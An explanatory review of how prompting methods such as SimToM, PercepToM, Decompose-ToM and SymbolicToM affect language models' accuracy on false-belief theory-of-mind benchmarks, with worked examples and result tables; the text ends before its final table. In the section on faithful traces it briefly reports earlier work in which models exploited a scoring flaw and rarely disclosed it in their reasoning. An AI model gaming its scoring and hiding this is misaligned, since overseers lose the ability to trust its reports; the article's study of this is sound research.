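# Perspective-taking and state-tracking prompts in theory-of-mind tasks for language models

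## What is a false-belief task, and what would count as reasoning through one?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. The term comes from a 1978 article in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. It is hard to test because most everyday beliefs are true. Someone who predicts that a friend will look for the milk in the fridge may have thought about the friend's mind, or may just know where the milk is. The false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, avoids this problem by using a character who missed a change and so believes something that is no longer true. Children begin to pass the task at around age four, according to one account cited in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten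 and van Duijn, 2026).

Researchers now give the same tasks to large language models. Michal Kosinski reported that newer models solved many of them. Tomer Ullman then showed in 2023 that trivial changes to the stories could make a model fail. Several groups have since looked for prompts that help. A filtering prompt, such as SimToM from *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023), has the model reduce the story to the events one character knows, then answer from that reduced story. A tracking prompt has the model write down the state of the world, or each character's beliefs, after each event. Such prompts often raise accuracy. It is harder to tell whether they do so by making the model reason about who saw what, and the answer depends a good deal on what the tasks require.

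### Mia, Noah and the key

Mia and Noah are in the kitchen, and the key is in the drawer. Mia leaves. Noah moves the key to the jar. Where does Mia think the key is?

Mia was out of the kitchen when Noah moved the key from the drawer to the jar, so she believes it is still in the drawer. A question about where she thinks the key is would be a false-belief question. In the matched true-belief control, Mia stays in the kitchen, watches the move, and correctly believes that the key is in the jar. A reality question concerns only where the key actually is.

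Mia's beliefs so far are all first-order, meaning they are about the world. A second-order belief is about someone else's belief, such as Noah's belief about what Mia believes. To see the difference, suppose that Mia leaves the kitchen but watches through a window while Noah moves the key, and Noah does not notice her. Mia now knows the key is in the jar, but Noah has no reason to think she does.

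| Version of the story | Where is the key? | Where does Mia think it is? | Where does Noah think Mia thinks it is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia leaves, Noah moves the key | jar | drawer | drawer |
| Mia stays and watches | jar | jar | jar |
| Mia leaves but watches through the window, unnoticed | jar | jar | drawer |

The typical error is to answer with the object's real location. The model's input contains the whole story, including the part Mia missed, and the jar is the most recent location given for the key. Wilf and colleagues illustrate this with a woman who fills a cup with whole milk and does not see a man replace it with oat milk. When asked which latte she believes the customer got, models often name the oat-milk latte, which the customer really received, even when instructed to reason step by step. In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar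 and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 80.5% of the true-belief questions about reworded object-moving stories, but only 38.5% of the false-belief ones. Guessing between two containers would have done better on the false-belief questions, so the model favoured the real location.

Models also make other kinds of errors. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models assigned probabilities to the containers where a character might look. The small GPT-4o-mini put only 12–35% on the correct container and spread the rest across the others, as if it had been asked where the object could be. The newer GPT-5 was close to perfect.

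A correct answer is harder to interpret than a wrong one. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) adopts two criteria for a valid test from the psychologists François Quesque and Yves Rossetti. The "non-merging" criterion requires the respondent's own view to differ from the character's, because otherwise nobody can tell which view produced the answer. True-belief questions fail this criterion by design, so they are useful only as controls. The "mentalizing" criterion requires that no simpler process could explain the success.

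A simpler process of this kind is a shortcut, a rule that gets answers right from wording, order or answer options without working out who knows what. The Mia story has several. "Name the first place mentioned" answers the false-belief question correctly but fails when Mia stays, and "name the last place mentioned" does the reverse. A slightly better rule, "if a character leaves, name the place where the object was when they left", gets both right and fails only on the window version. Some shortcuts come from the story's wording. Kim and colleagues give the example of a narrative which states that a character, Carlos, missed an event and is therefore unaware of an apple's current location, leaving the model very little to infer. Other shortcuts come from the answer options. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) suggests that models trained to reason at length may match their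 reasoning to the available options, which makes them vulnerable to distractors.

### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on these prompts comes from six sets of stories and questions.

ToMi, which Matthew Le and colleagues released in 2019, consists of short templated stories very similar to Mia's. *TimeToM* (2024) describes a template in which one character moves an object from one container to another, while a second character either is still in the room or has already left. The questions cover reality, memory ("Where was celery at the beginning?"), and first-order and second-order beliefs.

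BigToM has more natural narratives. In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) wrote a causal template with a desire, an action, a belief and an event that changes the world, then had GPT-4 fill it in. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. The true-belief and false-belief versions differ in whether Noor sees the swap.

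FANToM replaces narratives with 256 conversations that people leave and rejoin. In one, the others discuss Linda's golden retriever while Kailey is getting coffee, and the model is asked what breed Kailey would think Linda's dog is. The right answer is that she does not know, so the question tests whether a model can track a character's ignorance as much as a false belief. Under FANToM's strictest scores, a model gets credit only if it correctly answers every type of question about the same piece of information.

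Hi-ToM tests up to fourth-order beliefs ("Where does A4 think A3 thinks A2 thinks A1 thinks O is?"). In *HI-TOM*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) put five characters in each story, had some of them lie about the object's location, and listed assumptions about who believes whom. They also spread the correct answers evenly through the story, whereas in ToMi the answer is always one of the last two containers or the only two. With 15 answer options, chance accuracy is about 6.7%, according to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026).

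The last two use simulated household activity, shown in video and text. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *MMToM-QA* from 134 videos of one person looking for an object, with 600 two-choice questions about that person's beliefs and goals. *MuMA-ToM*, by Shi, Ye and colleagues (2024), shows two people who help, hinder or ignore each other, and its 900 questions include some about what one person believes the other's goal is. Both require inferring beliefs and goals from behaviour, as well as tracking who witnessed what. For example, if Emily walks past a wine glass without picking it up, she probably does not want a wine glass.

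*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes ToMi and BigToM as close to saturated, leaving little room for improvement. This is clearly right for BigToM. In 2025, Kim and colleagues had 510 online participants check a sample of its stories and kept the 249 on which people agreed. Without any added prompt, every model they tried scored between 93.6% and 99.2% on those stories. GPT-4 wrote the stories, which may slightly inflate the scores of OpenAI's models. ToMi is less clear-cut. In the same experiments, no combination of model and prompt scored above 77% on a reworded version of it, though the models were from 2024 and early 2025 and newer ones may well do better.

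The other four left more room for improvement in the same period. In tests by Yi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with step-by-step prompting scored 69.4% on MMToM-QA (humans scored 82.5%), 58.6% on MuMA-ToM (humans 93.5%) and 40.5% on FANToM (humans 87.5%). But scores rise sharply when researchers build a system around the model. In *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) got GPT-4o to 95% on MMToM-QA and 92.6% on MuMA-ToM. They also reached 95% on a subset of Hi-ToM's shortest stories. GPT-4 scored about 60% on the full Hi-ToM in 2023.

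### Chain of thought and faithful traces

A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Researchers first elicited it by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, and later found that adding "let's think step by step" was often enough. Reasoning models need neither, because their developers have used reinforcement learning to train them to write a long chain of thought before answering. Filtering and tracking prompts can be seen as prescribing what the chain of thought contains. The model has to write down what Mia knows, or what everyone believes after each event.

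A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. A trace is faithful if the answer depends on it, so that different reasoning would have led to a different answer. de Haan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models exploited a flaw in how their answers were scored and rarely mentioned it in their chain of thought, at least when they could exploit it without writing anything down. They conclude that reasoning models sometimes, but not always, include their true reasoning in the text.

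There is direct evidence that theory-of-mind benchmarks do not require much written reasoning. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained small models by reinforcement learning on stories like those of Hi-ToM, with rewards for the right answer and the right format. One model with 1.5 billion parameters went from 40.7% to 79.2% on Hi-ToM while its responses became 88.4% shorter, and it did not spell out anyone's beliefs. The model may still have tracked beliefs internally, but the result means that a high score and a sensible-looking reasoning trace must be established separately.

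### Two explanations for a higher score

If a filtering prompt turns a wrong answer about Mia into a right one, it may have made the model work out who witnessed each change and answer from that. Or it may have rewritten the input so that a rule or a telltale word was enough. In the filtered story, Mia and Noah are in the kitchen, the key is in the drawer, and Mia leaves. The drawer is the only location given for the key, so a program that prints that location would get the answer right. Similarly, a tracking prompt may lead the model to write "Mia thinks the key is in the drawer". The model can then answer by matching the words "Mia thinks" in the question to the same words in its trace.

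The two explanations partly overlap. Filtering prompts are designed to make the final step easy, and the hard part is supposed to come earlier, when the model decides which events to drop. The explanations differ on how the model makes that decision. It might consider what Mia could see, or it might follow a habit such as deleting everything after "Mia leaves". Both methods give the same result on the original story.

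True-belief questions help show whether a prompt makes the model work out who witnessed the move or merely hints that something is hidden from Mia. In the first case, the model should include the move in Mia's beliefs when she stays to see it, and it should answer accurately on both versions of the story. In the second, false-belief accuracy should rise and true-belief accuracy should fall. This second pattern has appeared even without a special prompt. In the reworded ToMi stories that Kim and colleagues used, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 96–100% on false-belief questions but 36–49% on true-belief questions. The false-belief scores alone would have hidden these errors. However, Gandhi and colleagues criticize ToMi's stories as often unclear about what characters perceive, so some answers marked wrong may be reasonable.

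A model could still pass both versions through the deleting habit, which works equally well whether Mia leaves or stays. Ruling that out requires altered stories in which the usual wording no longer indicates whether Mia could know about the change. For example, she might leave but watch through the window, or stay but be asleep. The first explanation predicts that the answer will follow what Mia could know. The deleting habit predicts that it will follow the familiar words, so the model would answer "drawer" whenever Mia leaves, even if she watches through the window.

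Liao and colleagues ran a controlled test along these lines with 50 Hi-ToM scenarios, separately varying where the object went and which characters had access to the move. When their system kept a separate record of the events available to each character, accuracy about beliefs after unseen moves rose from 22% to 99%. Accuracy about the object's real location was 100% with and without the records, so the earlier failures were not caused by losing track of the object. This is strong evidence that separating perspectives helps. It is weaker evidence of reasoning in the final answer, because the character's record omits the unseen move, and simply naming the last place in the record would work about as well.

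A model that fails an altered story may also still be able to infer what a character believes from what the character sees. Gandhi and colleagues discuss stories with transparent containers, which GPT-4 got wrong until they added a line saying that the character can see through the containers. They count this as an error about what the character sees, separate from inferring what the character believes as a result.

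To test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, an experimenter can edit a line of the trace and let the model continue from there. If "Mia thinks the key is in the drawer" becomes "Mia thinks the key is in the jar" and the answer stays "drawer", the answer did not depend on that line, and the trace was not faithful in that respect. If the answer changes to "jar", the line mattered, but this fits both explanations, since copying from the line that contains "Mia thinks" is itself a shortcut. A more informative test is to edit the earlier line that records who was in the kitchen when Noah moved the key, delete everything after it, and have the model write the rest. On the first explanation, Mia's belief state and the final answer should both change to match. If the model is following a habit triggered by "Mia leaves" in the original story, it should write "drawer" again despite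 the edit.

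## How does filtering a story to one character's knowledge work?

Filtering prompts began with SimToM, which Wilf and colleagues posted online in 2023 and published at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They based it on simulation theory, a view in philosophy and psychology that people understand others by first putting themselves in the other person's place and then answering as if they were there. A model given a story and a question together has to do both steps at once. Wilf and colleagues suspected that this was why models so often named the object's real location, so they gave each step its own prompt.

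### The two prompts

The first prompt does the filtering and the second asks the question. On the Mia story, they look like this:

| Stage | What the model receives | What it should write |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Mia and Noah are in the kitchen. The key is in the drawer. Mia leaves. Noah moves the key to the jar. Which events does Mia know about? | Mia and Noah are in the kitchen. The key is in the drawer. Mia leaves. |
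| Answer | Mia and Noah are in the kitchen. The key is in the drawer. Mia leaves. You are Mia. Where will Mia look for the key: drawer or jar? | drawer |

The model no longer has the original story at the second stage, and the jar appears only as an answer option. If Mia stays in the kitchen, a correct filter keeps every sentence, so the second prompt is almost the same as asking the original question.

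The prompts that Wilf and colleagues actually ran were longer. For ToMi, the first prompt included rules about who knows what. Characters know about everything they do and everything that happens in the room they are in. After leaving a room, they don't know what happens there unless they return. Such rules are closer to simulation theory's main rival, "theory theory", which holds that people understand each other by applying general rules. The rules also supply some of the reasoning that one might want the model to do itself. The model still has to apply them to the story, but it doesn't have to infer the link between being in a room and knowing what happened there. A model that followed the last rule literally would answer "drawer" even when Mia watches through the window.

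Under the BigToM prompt, the model should copy the story unchanged if the last sentence says that the character notices, sees or realizes the unexpected event. Otherwise, it should output only the sentences before the event. This suits BigToM because every story follows the same template, but it would not work on a story where the change comes early and the character later learns other things.

### How much accuracy did SimToM add?

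Wilf and colleagues tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, all from 2023. They used 1,000 ToMi questions, 100 from each of ten types, and 800 questions from BigToM. ToMi comes without answer options, and models often gave vague answers, such as the room instead of the container, so the researchers added the two containers as options. Guessing would therefore score 50% on both benchmarks. The Llama models could score well below that because they often declined to answer.

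A script took the first word of a BigToM story, or the third word of a ToMi question, as the character's name. The table gives accuracy on false-belief questions.

| Model | ToMi: no reasoning | ToMi: chain of thought | ToMi: SimToM | BigToM: no reasoning | BigToM: chain of thought | BigToM: SimToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.25% | 24.0% | 40.0% | 47.5% | 31.5% | 70.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 39.25% | 16.5% | 35.5% | 41.25% | 52.25% | 61.75% |
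| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.25% | 34.0% | 81.0% | 41.0% | 56.25% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4 | 25.5% | 74.25% | 87.75% | 89.0% | 93.25% | 92.0% |

On ToMi, chain of thought halved GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy, while SimToM raised it to 81%. On BigToM, GPT-4 scored 1.25 points lower with SimToM than with chain of thought, a difference of five questions out of 400. GPT-4 had little room to improve on BigToM, and it had also written the stories.

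GPT-4's score of 25.5% on ToMi without reasoning seems low for the strongest of the four models. It answered 99.5% of the first-order true-belief questions correctly but only 2% of the first-order false-belief ones, so it was naming the real location almost every time. With SimToM, it answered 95% of those false-belief questions correctly.

For the second-order question "Where does Noah think that Mia searches for the key?", SimToM filters the story to what Noah knows because "Noah" is the third word. Noah was present for the whole story, so the filter removes nothing, and the model still has to work out Mia's view by itself. This may be why GPT-4's gain over chain of thought came entirely from first-order false-belief questions, where accuracy rose from 63% to 95%. On second-order ones, accuracy fell from 85.5% to 80.5%.

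One reason to distrust the 47-point gap in false-belief accuracy between chain of thought and SimToM for GPT-3.5-Turbo is that the chain-of-thought prompt didn't include the rules about who knows what. When Wilf and colleagues added the rules, false-belief accuracy rose from 34% to 78.75%, just over two points short of SimToM. The rules therefore account for nearly the whole gap on the questions SimToM is meant to help with. Wilf and colleagues concluded that the rules had not inflated SimToM's advantage. Overall accuracy supports this, since it rose only from 64.1% to 66.6%, but the gain was small because true-belief accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48%.

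The other reason is that the baseline was unstable. In *PICTURE*, Jeon and Lee (2026) reran both methods with GPT-3.5-Turbo on the same questions. SimToM again scored 81%, but chain of thought scored 55.3%, which narrows the gap to about 26 points.

On true-belief questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 51% with SimToM, 54.25% without reasoning and 77.5% with plain chain of thought. Compared with chain of thought, SimToM raised the model's false-belief accuracy and lowered its true-belief accuracy, which is the pattern one would expect from a hint that something is hidden from the character. GPT-4's true-belief accuracy was 81.75% with SimToM and 61.75% with chain of thought. It improved on both kinds of question, which a simple shift towards answering with the old location can't explain.

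These models are now several generations old, and the gains were already smaller for their successors. Jeon and Lee found that GPT-4o scored 88.1% with SimToM and 83.3% with chain of thought on ToMi's false-belief questions. Results were mixed for three small open models released in 2024 and 2025. On ToMi, SimToM beat chain of thought by 3 points with Qwen3-8B and by 22 with Gemma 3 12B. But on BigToM's false-belief questions, Gemma scored 67.8% with SimToM and 80.3% with chain of thought.

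### What do the ablations rule out?

An ablation changes or removes one part of a method to find out whether that part matters. Wilf and colleagues ran theirs on GPT-3.5-Turbo.

| Version | ToMi, false belief | BigToM, false belief | ToMi, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimToM | 81.0% | 70.5% | 72.8% |
| Both steps in one prompt | 58.75% | 50.75% | 67.5% |
| Generic reasoning step instead of filtering | 31.75% | 37.25% | 46.8% |
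| Filtering with in-domain examples | 85.5% | 90.5% | 79.3% |
| Oracle filter | 96% | 96% | 82% |

In the one-prompt version, the model had to list what the character knows and then answer from that list in a single response. Its accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions was lower than when it answered without reasoning. Wilf and colleagues take this as support for their idea that models need separate steps for filtering the story and answering the question. However, the lower accuracy could instead be due to the full story remaining in the model's context while it answers.

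In an October 2026 experiment, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* tested an adapted SimToM with two separate prompts, the second of which contained both the model's notes on the characters' perspectives and the original story. On Hi-ToM, this changed the accuracy of three open models by −1.9, +0.4 and −0.9 points. On OpenToM, a benchmark of longer narratives, two of the models gained 5 to 6 points and the third lost about 1. Using two prompts without removing any of the story did not help much, which suggests that the removal matters. But this is only weak evidence, because the stories, the models and the wording of the first prompt all differed from the original experiment.

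The generic reasoning version also used two prompts. The model first reasoned step by step about the story, then answered from that reasoning. It scored 31.75% on ToMi, which rules out calling the model twice as the only reason SimToM works. The result would be stronger if we knew that the reasoning prompt included the rules about who knows what, but Wilf and colleagues don't print it. Their chain-of-thought runs show how much those rules can matter.

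Adding worked examples tested whether the model could filter better. For ToMi, these were three stories with correct lists of what one character knew. False-belief accuracy rose by 4.5 points and true-belief accuracy rose from 51% to 62.75%, so the examples did not merely encourage the model to delete more. On BigToM, the gain was 20 points. The BigToM prompt instructed the model to find the sentence in which the situation changes, check whether the character notices, and cut the story at that sentence if not. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better perspective-taking and how much from a better description of the stories' template.

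For the oracle filter, four paid annotators removed text from the stories. They worked from the same instructions as the model, could not make any other changes, and did not see the questions or the answer options. GPT-3.5-Turbo then answered from their reduced stories and got 96% of the false-belief questions right on both benchmarks. Since even a 2023 model could nearly always say what the character believed when given a well-filtered story, most of SimToM's errors must have come from the filtering rather than the answering. Jeon and Lee later found filtering errors when they checked 50 of the model's filtered stories by hand. Wilf and colleagues conclude that models with human-level perspective-taking could nearly solve these benchmarks. However, a model could also get the same score if a simple rule were enough to answer a filtered story.

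Over all ToMi question types, the oracle filter reached only 82%. False-belief and true-belief questions each make up 40% of the set, and the other 20% are about memory and reality. If the model got all of those right, as it did with ordinary SimToM, its true-belief accuracy must have been about 59%. That is close to the 54.25% it scored with no filter and no reasoning, so the oracle filter helped mainly on false-belief questions, where the character missed something. This makes sense because a true-belief story contains little for a filter to remove.

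### When the narrator does not know everything

In ToMi and BigToM, the narrator reports every event, so taking a character's perspective always means removing some of them. To see what would happen with more realistic text, Wilf and colleagues picked 30 questions by hand from CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension dataset built on everyday narratives such as blog posts, and read GPT-3.5-Turbo's responses.

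One post was about someone whose romantic interest had not replied to a message. The writer couldn't report what the other person was thinking, and the model filled this in by writing, from that person's point of view, that they might not have been fully invested in the relationship yet or might have had other priorities "such as schoolwork". The post mentioned studying only in passing, but the right answer depended on it.

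However, Wilf and colleagues write that the additions were often closer to hallucination than to inference. In one case, the model produced a detailed perspective based on a premise that appeared nowhere in the text. They report no accuracy score for this trial, and 30 hand-picked questions could not support a reliable one. The trial still shows that a filter can only work when the text contains everything the character knows. If something is missing, the model has to supply it, and inventions can't be caught at the second prompt because it does not include the original text.

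### PercepToM: who perceived what, and what do they believe?

SimToM's first prompt requires the model to infer whether Mia saw the move and, from that, whether she knows about it. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, tested these two inferences separately. They labelled every sentence in 600 ToMi story-question pairs, and every utterance in most of FANToM's short conversations, with the characters who perceived it. They then gave eight models two tasks. In perception inference, the model had to produce the labels. In perception-to-belief inference, it received the text with the correct labels and had to answer the usual questions.

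On average, the models labelled 78% of ToMi sentences and 93% of FANToM utterances correctly, and most did about equally well on true-belief and false-belief stories. Even one wrong label can make an answer wrong. If a model labelled 95% of sentences correctly and its errors were independent, nearly half of all twelve-sentence stories would contain at least one error. Most such errors are harmless, though, because they concern other characters or sentences that don't matter to the question.

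The correct labels did not consistently improve accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo answered 78% of ToMi's false-belief questions correctly from the plain story and 72.3% from the labelled one. Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 32%. Some models improved, such as Claude 3 Haiku, which rose from 29% to 72.4%. The labelled stories were structured data instead of ordinary sentences, which may have lowered some models' accuracy. Even so, a model that could reliably infer "Mia does not know it" from "Noah is the only one who saw this" should have answered these questions easily.

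Jung and colleagues built their method, PercepToM, around this weakness. It has three steps:

1. The model lists each sentence together with the characters who perceived it. The prompt again supplies a rule, that characters perceive everything in their own location and nothing elsewhere.
2. A short program keeps the sentences that have the target character's name in the list and drops the rest.
3. The model answers the question from the sentences that remain.

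For the Mia story, the model would list both Mia and Noah as present for the first three sentences, and only Noah for the move to the jar. The program would keep the first three sentences, the same ones SimToM should produce. Unlike in SimToM, the model only lists who was present, and ordinary code deletes the sentences for which Mia was absent.

Jung and colleagues also ran steps 2 and 3 with the correct labels in place of the model's own. Comparing this with the perception-to-belief task tests removal much more cleanly than the one-prompt version of SimToM does, because both use the same correct labels. The table shows accuracy on ToMi.

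| Model | False belief: full labelled story | False belief: only what the character perceived | True belief: full labelled story | True belief: only what the character perceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.3% | 99.3% | 98.0% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.3% | 99.3% | 85.4% | 66.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38.4% | 98.7% | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 32.0% | 98.0% | 81.0% | 67.7% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.7% | 97.0% | 89.4% | 75.7% |

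Removing the events a character did not see raised every model's accuracy on false-belief questions to 97% or higher. Jung and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models lack what psychologists call inhibitory control, the ability to suppress irrelevant information. The models had been told that Mia did not see the move, but they could not ignore it while it was in the text.

The true-belief columns are harder to explain. Accuracy fell by 10 to 19 points for four of the five models, even though there was little to remove from those stories. The labels may have been useful cues, since Mia's name stands right next to the sentence about the move only in the full version. Whatever the cause, a correct filter did not make these models good at both kinds of question.

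With the models' own labels, PercepToM usually but not always beat chain of thought. GPT-4 Turbo answered every false-belief question on ToMi correctly, compared with 93% for chain of thought, and its true-belief accuracy rose from 70% to 82.4%. For GPT-4o, chain of thought was better on both false beliefs (98.7% against 91.5%) and true beliefs (73.4% against 65.9%). PercepToM helped more on FANToM. Under that benchmark's strict scoring, GPT-4o scored 1.7% on false-belief conversations without reasoning, 24.1% with chain of thought and 56.6% with PercepToM. The other four models stayed at or below 31%.

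Jung and colleagues criticize SimToM for using prompts that they consider tailored to ToMi and BigToM, and PercepToM mostly did better than SimToM in their own runs. The gap was largest for GPT-4o on ToMi's false-belief questions, where SimToM scored 45% and PercepToM scored 91.5%. But Jeon and Lee measured 88.1% for both methods with the same model. The answer format may explain part of the discrepancy. Jeon and Lee used the questions from the original SimToM experiment, which offer two containers to choose from, while Jung and colleagues' ToMi prompts ask for the most detailed position possible and give no options. Because SimToM's score differs by 43 points between the two papers, these results don't settle which filter is better.

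### Decompose-ToM: filtering again for nested beliefs

Neither method filters the story a second time when a question is about what one character thinks another believes. *Decompose-ToM* (Sarangi, Elgarf and Salam, 2025) applies the filter once for each character in the question. For example, in the version of the story where Mia watches through the window and Noah does not notice her, the question is where Noah thinks Mia thinks the key is.

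1. The model names the first character in the question, Noah, and rewrites the question as if someone were asking him directly: "Where does Mia think the key is?"
2. It goes through the story one sentence at a time and decides whether Noah knows about each. As it does so, it keeps a short record of who is in which room. Noah's version of the story contains everything except Mia watching through the window.
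3. It repeats both steps for Mia, starting from Noah's version. In that version Mia has simply left, so the move to the jar drops out. The question is now "Where is the key?"
4. No characters remain in the question, so the model answers it from what is left of the story, using chain of thought. The key is in the drawer.

The order matters. Filtering to Mia's knowledge first would keep the move, because she saw it, and the answer would come out as "jar".

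Sarangi and colleagues tested this on Hi-ToM, after adding sentences to the stories that made clear which room each container was in. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Method | First-order | Second-order | Third-order | Fourth-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 74.2% | 53.3% | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| SimToM | 75.0% | 55.0% | 48.3% | 43.3% |
| Decompose-ToM | 76.7% | 86.7% | 87.5% | 83.3% |

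Filtering the story once barely improved accuracy here, while filtering it repeatedly nearly doubled accuracy on fourth-order questions. The three methods scored about the same on first-order questions, where Decompose-ToM also filters only once. This is good evidence that the gain comes from the repetition, not from the sentence-by-sentence procedure or the record of who is where.

Llama 3 70B showed a similar pattern and even improved with depth, from 74.2% on first-order questions to 87.5% on fourth-order ones, which should be harder. Sarangi and colleagues suggest that a longer story contains more to distract the model, and each round of filtering shortens the story. Shorter stories may also mention fewer containers and so leave fewer wrong answers to choose.

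The two weaker models gained less. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, filtering scored slightly below the best of the other methods on first-order and second-order questions and only 2 to 5 points above it on the rest. Sarangi and colleagues attributed this to errors that compound from one round to the next. For example, if the model wrongly omits "Mia leaves" from Noah's version, Mia still seems to be in the kitchen in the next round, so she counts as a witness to the move and the answer becomes "jar". A question with four characters has four rounds in which such an error can occur.

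Repetition made little difference for the stronger models on FANToM, where the questions go no deeper than second-order beliefs. GPT-4o scored 88.4% on short conversations and 86.2% on long ones, while SimToM scored 90.4% and 84.7%. Both did far better than chain of thought, which scored 74% and 64.7%. These scores are for two-choice questions, so they are not comparable with the much lower scores under FANToM's strict scoring.

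Decompose-ToM can also require many more model calls than SimToM, which makes two per question. Decompose-ToM makes up to two per sentence, then goes through the reduced story again for the next character. For a Hi-ToM story of 17 sentences, the first round alone can take 34 calls. The extra calls may not improve accuracy if the model is weak. When Jeon and Lee ran Decompose-ToM with GPT-3.5-Turbo, it scored 66.3% on ToMi's false-belief questions, nearly 15 points below SimToM.

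## How do prompts trace each belief update?

Some methods rely entirely on the language model to track who believes what, while others do most of the tracking with ordinary code or a separately trained model. Both kinds use the same rule for when a belief changes.

### The update rule

An event changes a character's belief only if the character perceives it. Noah's belief about Mia's belief changes only if he perceives the event and also perceives that Mia does.

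Let B(Mia) be the place where Mia believes the key is, and B(Noah, Mia) the place where Noah believes that Mia believes it is. For every event in the story:

- If Mia perceives the event, update B(Mia). Otherwise, leave it as it was.
- If Noah perceives the event and perceives that Mia perceives it, update B(Noah, Mia). Otherwise, leave it as it was.

Each additional character in the chain adds another "perceives that". The table applies the rule to the version where Mia watches through the window and Noah doesn't notice.

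| Event | Who perceives it? | Does Noah perceive that Mia does? | Key | B(Mia) | B(Noah, Mia) | B(Mia, Noah) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia and Noah are in the kitchen | both | yes | not yet given | none | none | none |
| The key is in the drawer | both | yes | drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| Mia leaves | both | yes | drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| Mia looks in through the window | Mia | no | drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer |
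| Noah moves the key to the jar | both | no | jar | jar | drawer | jar |

Both characters perceive the move, but B(Noah, Mia) stays at "drawer" because Noah doesn't know that Mia is watching. B(Mia, Noah) changes to "jar" because Mia can see that Noah knows what he is doing. Asking which events both characters perceived therefore isn't enough, because the answer is the same whichever name comes first, while the two nested beliefs differ.

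Dynamic epistemic logic, a formal system for describing how beliefs change, gets this case right. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *DEL-ToM*, use it to define belief updates in false-belief stories. The logic represents a character's beliefs as a set of possible worlds. Mia believes that the key is in the jar if it is in the jar in every world she considers possible. Events work in a similar way: for each thing that might be happening, the logic specifies what each character takes to be happening. The window version needs three events:

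- Watched move: Noah moves the key and Mia sees him.
- Unwatched move: Noah moves the key and Mia doesn't see him.
- No move: the key stays in the drawer.

Noah moves the key while Mia watches. Mia knows she is watching, but Noah thinks she isn't. If she weren't watching, Noah would still know that he was moving the key, but Mia would think that no one was moving it.

The "product update" pairs each old world w with every event e that could occur in it, and each pair (w, e) is a new world. From (w, e), Mia considers (v, f) possible exactly when she considered v possible from w and, while e is happening, considers it possible that f is happening. Before the move, everyone agreed that the key was in the drawer, so only the events matter here. The actual event is a watched move. Noah takes it for an unwatched move, which Mia would take for no move, so B(Noah, Mia) is the drawer. Mia takes it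 for a watched move, which Noah would take for an unwatched move, so B(Mia, Noah) is the jar.

Wu and colleagues hold that a model is reasoning about minds only if it can derive every belief state along the way. A model can easily guess a final answer such as "drawer", but it is much less likely to guess a whole column of the table correctly. Wu and colleagues also trained a verifier on belief states computed with this logic. Using it to choose among many candidate traces raised the average accuracy of Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B on Hi-ToM from 47.4% to 81%.

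### SymbolicToM: a graph for every chain of beliefs

Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, gave most of the updating to an algorithm. Their system, SymbolicToM, keeps one graph of the real world and a separate graph for every chain of characters, such as B(Mia) or B(Noah, Mia). The nodes are people, objects, containers and rooms, and the edges are relations such as "is in". For each sentence of the story, the system takes four steps:

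1. A small model trained to detect contradictions finds the edges that the sentence makes false.
2. GPT-3 states the result of the sentence, such as "The key is in the jar", and the system adds this as a new edge.
3. The system lists as witnesses all characters whose nodes connect to the new edge, which usually means everyone in the same room.
4. It deletes the edges that are now false.

The deletion comes last because "Mia leaves" would otherwise disconnect Mia from the kitchen before the system could count her as a witness to her own departure. The system then updates every belief graph whose characters are all witnesses.

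A single witness list can't represent the window version. If the list contains only Noah, because Mia is outside the kitchen, B(Mia) wrongly stays at "drawer". If it also includes Mia, B(Mia) will be right, but B(Noah, Mia) will wrongly change to "jar". Sclar and colleagues discuss the first problem, pointing out that "Anne is in the USA" doesn't make Anne a witness to everything that happens there. They suggest asking a language model whether each person could have seen the event, but this would not fix the second problem.

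Characters also learn things the story doesn't mention, such as when they walk into a room and look around. SymbolicToM handles this by copying everything that the real-world graph connects to a witness into that witness's own graph. If this rule were applied literally, Mia would learn that the key is in the jar as soon as she came back, even if the jar were closed. But in ToMi, a character knows about a move only if she was in the room when it happened.

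To answer "Where does Noah think that Mia thinks the key is?", SymbolicToM selects the graph B(Noah, Mia), retrieves the story sentences behind its edges, and gives them to the language model with the question "Where is the key?" The prompt contains no statements about anyone's beliefs, and the graph is used only to choose which story sentences to include.

Sclar and colleagues tested nine models on a corrected version of ToMi, with 100 questions of each type. The table shows accuracy without and with SymbolicToM for four of them.

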